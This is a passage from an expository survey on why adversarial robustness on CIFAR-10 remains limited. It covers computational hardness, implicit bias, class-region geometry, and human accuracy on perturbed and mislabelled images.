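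Li and colleagues conjecture that this is the real reason for low robust test accuracy, and that better training methods won't remove it. However, their theorem is about the worst choice of $\phi$, which is as patternless as the one in the hypercube problem. If photographs were labelled that way, no network of ordinary size could reach 85% robust accuracy on new images.

Realistic data may be less demanding. Li and colleagues also study data on a curved surface with $k$ dimensions inside the larger space, although only for l-infinity attacks. The required size is then exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. Their lower bound for the worst case is about

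$$\left(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

If CIFAR-10 had 28 dimensions, the bound would be only a few hundred weights for $\epsilon=8/255$, ignoring constants. Every network in use is larger than that, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a network of that size would be enough.

### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Finding a robust classifier might take far too long even if one exists, fits into an ordinary network and can be identified from the available images. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) list this as one of four explanations for the failure of known methods in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. The others are that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too many examples, and that researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm.

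One argument is that the number of examples needn't be the obstacle. If a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner can test every candidate on the training set and keep the most robust one. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the length of the list. This procedure may take exponential time, and its guarantee is weak for deep networks because the list is so long. For a network with 267 million 32-bit weights, the natural logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 6 billion.

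They then construct a problem for l2 attacks in which computation is the obstacle. An ordinary linear classifier is easy to learn, and a polynomial number of examples contains enough information for robustness at a large radius. But an algorithm that learns only through statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to be robust at even a tiny radius. A statistical query asks for an average over the whole distribution, such as the average gradient of a loss, and returns it with a small error. Gradient descent learns this way, so the result covers the standard method of training networks.

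*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the restriction to statistical queries with a cryptographic assumption. One class consists of truly random bit strings, and the other of strings from a pseudo-random generator, which look random to anyone without a secret key. An extra coordinate again reveals the class until an attacker erases it. The learner would then have to break the generator, which should be impossible in a reasonable time, although someone with the key can still tell the classes apart.

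In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out that the person with the key has an efficient method only if the attacker changes a constant number of bits. They raise this limit with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to a message to recover it after damage. In their version, an efficient robust classifier exists even if the attacker flips an eighth of all the bits.

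Their result is about flipped bits, but it has an l2 counterpart. If the classifier first rounds every value to 0 or 1, an attacker has to move a value by at least 0.5 to flip it. Flipping 384 of 3,072 bits then takes an l2 perturbation of about 9.8, almost twenty times the benchmark radius. So computational hardness can appear even when there is a classifier that tolerates very large l2 perturbations.

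Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that photographs are like this. They prove that any problem in which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn can be turned into a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography is based on such functions, and Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised if classifying photographs produced one. They suggest, more optimistically, that an efficient training method exists for natural problems but nobody has found it yet.

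This argument applies only to problems that are hard in a strict sense, meaning that a single efficient attacker can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to the accuracy of guessing. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% and the record network reaches 85%, so the problem is not hard in that sense. Going from 85% to 95% might still take an impractical amount of computation without any consequences for cryptography.

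### When a robust learner has to leave its own class

Training normally searches for the best network in a chosen class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that this can fail even if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. They showed that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that some of these classes require an improper learner, which is allowed to return a classifier from outside the class.

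A small example shows how this happens under l2 attacks. It has 100 images of cats, all more than 1.0 apart, and a class of classifiers that answer "cat" almost everywhere. Each classifier has flaws near exactly 50 of the images, and each flaw is a single point, within 0.5 of the image, that the classifier labels "dog". No two classifiers share a flaw. Only 50 of the images ever occur, and one classifier in the class has no flaws near any of them.

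A learner that has seen 10 of these images can discard every classifier with a flaw near those 10. Any remaining classifier has its 50 flaws among the other 90 images, and the learner cannot know which of those 90 will occur. On average, 22 of the flaws lie near images that do occur, so the robust error is about 44%. But a majority vote of any three classifiers, which is outside the class, is always right because no two of them are wrong at the same point.

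The distinction between proper and improper learning is less clear in deep learning, because a large network can contain several smaller ones and a vote among them. The theorem is therefore partly another argument for larger networks. It also suggests that a committee of separately trained networks could be much more robust than its members. However, voting works so well in the theorem's example because the flaws never coincide, whereas a perturbation that fools one real network often fools another.

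### The solutions that gradient descent prefers

Many settings of a network's weights may fit the same training images. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though no term in the loss favours them, a tendency called implicit bias. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that ordinary training favours simple features that are easy to fit and neglects complex, robust ones.

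One form of this bias is feature averaging. Suppose the data form $k$ tight clusters, each labelled $+1$ or $-1$. The centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ all have length $R$ and are perpendicular to one another. A network could classify the clusters in two ways.

It could add up all the centres, each with the sign of its label, and use the sum $w=\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ as the weights of a linear classifier. The score at the centre $\mu_j$ is then $y_jR^2$, which has the right sign. Since $w$ has length $R\sqrt k$, the distance from each centre to the decision boundary is

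$$\frac{R^2}{R\sqrt k}=\frac{R}{\sqrt k}.$$

Or it could use a separate detector for each cluster, which responds only if the input is more than halfway towards that cluster's centre:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mu_j\cdot x}{R^2}-\frac12\right).$$

An attacker then has to move a centre by at least $R/2$ to change its label. With 100 clusters and $R=4$, the averaged classifier fails at an l2 distance of 0.4 and the separate detectors at 2, although both classify the clean data perfectly. The averaged classifier is fragile because a small step along $w$ moves the input slightly towards every cluster of the other class, and these effects add up in the classifier's output.

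Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that gradient descent leads two-layer networks to such fragile solutions when the centres are nearly perpendicular. The trained networks classify new clean examples well, but even wide ones are fooled by l2 perturbations of length proportional to $R/\sqrt k$. Other networks exist that withstand perturbations of length proportional to $R$.

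The theorem is about ordinary training. In the example, attacks at radius 0.5 would fool the averaged classifier on every cluster, so adversarial training would change the weights until the loss fell. Implicit bias is therefore a good explanation of why ordinary networks have almost no robustness. It could explain the record network's errors only if a weaker form of it remained under adversarial training, perhaps favouring solutions that are robust around the training images but fragile around new ones. Such a bias would be consistent with the small gains from larger networks, but so would a shortage of data.

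### Sensitivity where the images do not vary

Gradient descent can also leave a network sensitive to changes that never occur in the training images. A neuron in the first layer computes $w\cdot x$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is a multiple of the input $x$. If all the training images lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, every update to $w$ does too, so the component of $w$ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

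Suppose, for example, that the images vary in only 512 of the 3,072 directions, and that a neuron starts with a random weight vector $w$ of length 1. The part of $w$ outside the subspace has length about 0.91. It has no effect on the neuron's input for clean images, but a perturbation of length 0.5 in its direction changes that input by about 0.46.

Real photographs vary a little in every direction, so CIFAR-10 images lie only approximately in a subspace. In ordinary training, weight decay also shrinks the weights for directions outside the subspace over a long run. Adversarial training affects those weights directly, because perturbed images leave the subspace and make the loss depend on them. For a linear classifier, the l2 penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ includes the components of $w$ in directions where the data never vary.

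Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples that stay on the surface where natural images lie. Fragility away from that surface therefore can't fully explain why adversarial examples exist.

### How many dimensions a class region fills

Salvatore and colleagues propose a broader geometric account. They look at all the images that a network assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9. For the class "cat", this region contains photographs of cats but may also contain vast numbers of images that look like noise. If the region extends in nearly every direction, most images will lie close to it, and a small perturbation can move them into it.

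To sample the region, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class. After each step, they clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9 and start again from fresh noise.

They measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

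$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5 because most of the variance is in one direction. A second method estimates the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. It gives only lower limits for the networks, since a reliable estimate in many dimensions would take too many samples.

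| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks (l-infinity) | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

The region of an ordinary network thus spreads through nearly all of the 3,072 available dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional regions, and lower-dimensional regions tended to be farther from random noise in l2 distance. Some of the images sampled for the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer. The same trends held on ImageNet.

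All the robust accuracies in the comparison are for l-infinity attacks at radius 8/255. One of the 18 networks uses the l-infinity version of the recipe behind the l2 record, so l2 networks may well show a similar pattern. However, these results do not establish the dimensions of l2 networks.

The correlation also doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training could reduce both separately. The way the samples are produced may also strengthen the correlation. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are still mostly noise and keep the noise's high dimension. A robust network needs a longer search, which leaves less of the noise in the sample. Dimension and distance therefore partly measure the same thing.

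The threshold of 0.9 also makes robust and ordinary networks hard to compare. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to their answer on test images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often exceed 95%. The threshold therefore selects typical cases for ordinary networks but extreme cases for robust ones. Lower confidence might account for some of the fall in dimension, and repeating the measurement with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much.

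Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simple model in which the class region is an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its l2 distance from a random image falls from about 22 to about 7 (squared distances of about 500 and 50). Even the smaller distance is fourteen times the benchmark radius of 0.5, within which an ordinary network fails on practically every CIFAR-10 image. In this model, then, filling every dimension doesn't bring the region nearly close enough to explain those failures.

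## Do some perturbed images no longer deserve their label?

The explanations so far assume that a perturbation inside the ball never changes what an image shows, so the network's answer under attack is a mistake whenever it differs from the original label. Suppose a blurred photograph of a horse could almost pass for a deer, and an attack slightly changes the shading around the head until people see a deer. If the network also answers "deer", the benchmark counts an error because the original label is "horse".

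### Too sensitive or too invariant

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways to fail. A classifier is too sensitive if a perturbation changes its answer but not what people see. It is too invariant if a perturbation changes what people see but not its answer. Let $O(x)$ be the label that people would give an image, or $\bot$ if they can't label it. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the shortest perturbation that gives it a different label in people's eyes has length

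$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

If the attack radius is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that people would label differently, then the ball around $x$ contains such an image. A classifier that agrees with people on that image fails the benchmark on $x$, so it can pass only by being too invariant, keeping the original label where people would change it.

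No single radius avoids both failures, because l2 distance doesn't match how different two images look to people. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which an l2 perturbation of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a similar example from MNIST, where a 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in l2, and a noisy copy of a digit can be further from the original than a digit of another class. A distance that always ranked images as people do would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it would let you classify any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled image.

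To measure how often labels change, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits and showed them to 40 people. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it within the allowed budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The l0 norm in the table is the number of pixels changed.

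| Change to MNIST digits | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| l0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These are large changes. Turning 26 black pixels white already moves an image an l2 distance of about 5.1, so the table doesn't show that labels change at an l2 radius of 0.5.

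The experiment also tested a network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under l-infinity attacks of radius 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people label differently.

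Images that have lost their label therefore limit only classifiers that classify images as people do. A different classifier can still give the original label, which the benchmark counts as correct. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset and survive large perturbations, but don't match what people look at. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. CIFAR-10 may have such features too. In the conflict calculations, almost nothing in the training images prevented a classifier from keeping every original label at radius 0.5.

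### People's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how well people classify CIFAR-10 images perturbed by l-infinity attacks at radius 8/255. They ran AutoAttack on their best network, which has 73.71% robust accuracy, and kept the 2,629 attacked test images that it misclassified. Three members of the research team chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or high, as did GPT-4. The three team members also classified the unperturbed versions.

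On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. This gives 90.46% for the average person and 85.31% for GPT-4.

People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions of these 2,629 images than on the clean ones, which accounts for roughly six points of the estimated 9.5-point shortfall. The rest arises because these images are harder than average, and people mislabelled some of them even without the attack.

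The 90% could be too high, because people might fail on some of the other 7,371 images, which nobody showed them. It could also be too low, because three people can miss things that a larger group would notice, and these three had no extensive training for the task. As Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the figure doesn't measure how well people withstand attacks, because the attack searched for the network's weaknesses rather than people's.

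Bartoldson and colleagues then counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. The others showed no clear object.

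Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. This correction favours the network because it removes invalid images only from its failures. Some of the 7,371 images it classified correctly may also be invalid, because people would no longer give them the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that any classifier must fail on invalid images except by chance, but the MNIST network that kept the original label on 96% of altered digits is a counterexample.

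### Does this carry over to l2 radius 0.5?

No published study appears to have measured people's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under l2 attacks at radius 0.5. The perturbations in the l-infinity study can be 3.5 times as large in l2 norm, so an l2 attacker has much less room to change what an image shows.

An l2 attacker can still concentrate the change in a small area. Within a radius of 0.5, the attacker can shift every value in an 8-by-8-pixel patch, a sixteenth of the picture, by about 9/255. That is slightly more than the 8/255 by which the l-infinity attacker can shift every value in the whole picture. It might be enough to change the correct label if one small detail separates two classes, such as the shape of an ear in a blurred photograph of a cat or dog.

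The best evidence on how l2 attacks affect people comes from larger photographs. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested 119 people on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, grouped into nine classes of animals. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds. The researchers computed perturbations with l2 radii from 0.1 to 50 on ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways.

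Perturbations computed on an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers at radii up to 30. At radius 30, perturbations computed on a network trained against l2 attacks of radius 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. For comparison, random noise of that length is harmless, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Adversarial training evidently makes a network's weaknesses more like people's, so images that fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too.

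The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the result, since the disruption was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that adversarial examples raised people's error rates when they had little time to look. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, those perturbations, which came from networks without adversarial training, generally did no harm once people had enough time.

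A rough conversion makes the radii comparable. An ImageNet image at this size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same average change per value has seven times the l2 length:

| Attack | l2 length on CIFAR-10 | Equivalent length on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, l2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, l-infinity 8/255, whole budget | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Radius that changed 90% of answers | 4.3 | 30 |

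Gaziv and colleagues report that their most efficient targeted attack began to noticeably affect people, defined as a 10% chance of choosing the target, at a radius of about 9. The l-infinity benchmark, converted to l2, is above that radius, and the l2 benchmark is well below it. Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a robust network.

This suggests that invalid images are rarer at l2 radius 0.5 than in the l-infinity study, but the conversion is crude. Even before an attack, CIFAR-10 photographs give people less detail to recognize than ImageNet photographs do. The ImageNet results are also averages over many photographs, while the benchmark's failures are the images that are easiest to disturb. A simple, direct test would be to have people label the 1,503 attacked images on which the l2 record network fails.

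### Mislabelled and ambiguous test images

Some labels are wrong before any attack. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to pick out 275 suspicious images among the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. They showed each one to five people, along with the official label and the label the network's predictions suggested. They counted an image as mislabeled if fewer than three of the five people accepted the official label.

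They confirmed 54 errors, or 0.54% of the test set. Most people preferred the suggested label in only 18 of these cases. In 4 cases most people rejected both labels, and in the other 32 there was no majority. The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody checked the images that the method didn't flag. The same procedure found errors in 5.85% of the CIFAR-100 test set and at least 5.83% of the ImageNet validation set, so wrong labels could matter much more there.

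Ambiguity is more common than error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, note that people disagreed about more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. But a single dissenting answer counts as disagreement, and some of those answers may be accidental. If 50 people labelled each image and each chose the wrong button 1% of the time, about 39% of clear images would have at least one wrong answer.

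Classifiers' accuracy in predicting the official labels is a better check. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, so ambiguity in the unperturbed images can't force many errors. It could still matter under attack, because an image that is already close to another class needs only a small perturbation to cross into it. Zhang and Evans suggest letting a classifier decline to answer when the label is uncertain, but the benchmark doesn't allow this.

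### Limits derived from the Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can reach on a distribution without an attacker. If 90% of the images that look exactly like a certain photograph are cats and 10% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 10% of the time. Averaged over all images $x$, the Bayes error is

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\max_k p(k\mid x)\right],$$

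where $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability of class $k$ given the image. Robust error can't be lower than this, whatever the norm.

Zhang and Sun try to derive a stricter limit for robust accuracy. They spread each image's label evenly over the ball around it, which mixes the labels wherever balls from different classes overlap. They prove that the Bayes error of this blurred distribution is at least as high as that of the original. Their limit counts every point too close to the boundary between classes as a failure and adds the remaining label uncertainty elsewhere.

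They calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49% at an l-infinity radius of only 2/255. The best published result had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so certified training would already be close to its limit. They also calculate that the limit falls as the radius grows, under both l-infinity and l2 attacks. The calculation needs the full distribution of each class, which nobody knows, so they estimate it by placing a smooth bump of probability around each available image. In 3,072 dimensions, this estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape and width of the bumps.

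The limit conflicts with measured results. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of that radius, can't be lower. The limit is supposed to apply to every classifier, with or without a certificate. It could hold only if AutoAttack overstated this network's robust accuracy by more than six points, which would be unusual for a conventional network.

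The printed formula can be wrong even when the distribution is known exactly. Suppose all images of one class lie at $-0.6$ on a line, all images of the other lie at $0.6$, and the attack radius is 0.5. A boundary at 0 gives 100% robust accuracy, but the formula gives a limit of 70% because it in effect applies the attack twice. It first spreads the two classes over the intervals from $-1.1$ to $-0.1$ and from $0.1$ to $1.1$. It then counts every point within 0.5 of the other class's interval as a failure, which is 30% of the total.

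Zhang and Sun also prove a bound that counts every image with an uncertain label as a failure, because no single answer can match all the labels the image might have. People disagree on a third of CIFAR-10 images, so this bound would limit robust accuracy to below 67% at any radius. The l2 record is 85%, which is possible because the benchmark gives each test image one fixed label. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the approach to classifiers that are allowed to fail on a small part of the ball, and finds that the limit rises as that part grows.

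### How much of the l2 shortfall this could explain

The confirmed label errors can account for at most 54 of the l2 record network's 1,503 failures, or about half a percentage point.

Invalid images could account for more, but their number at l2 radius 0.5 is unknown. In the l-infinity study, 28% of the network's failures were invalid images. The same share of the l2 network's failures would be about 416 images, or 4.2 points. The true figure is probably lower because the l2 perturbations are much smaller. It could be higher if most of the easily fixed failures are already gone, because invalid images would then make up a larger share of the rest. Together with the label errors, this estimate covers less than a third of the missing 15 points.

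People's estimated accuracy under the larger l-infinity perturbations is 90.46%. Even if they did no better at l2 radius 0.5, they would still be about 5.5 points ahead of the record network.
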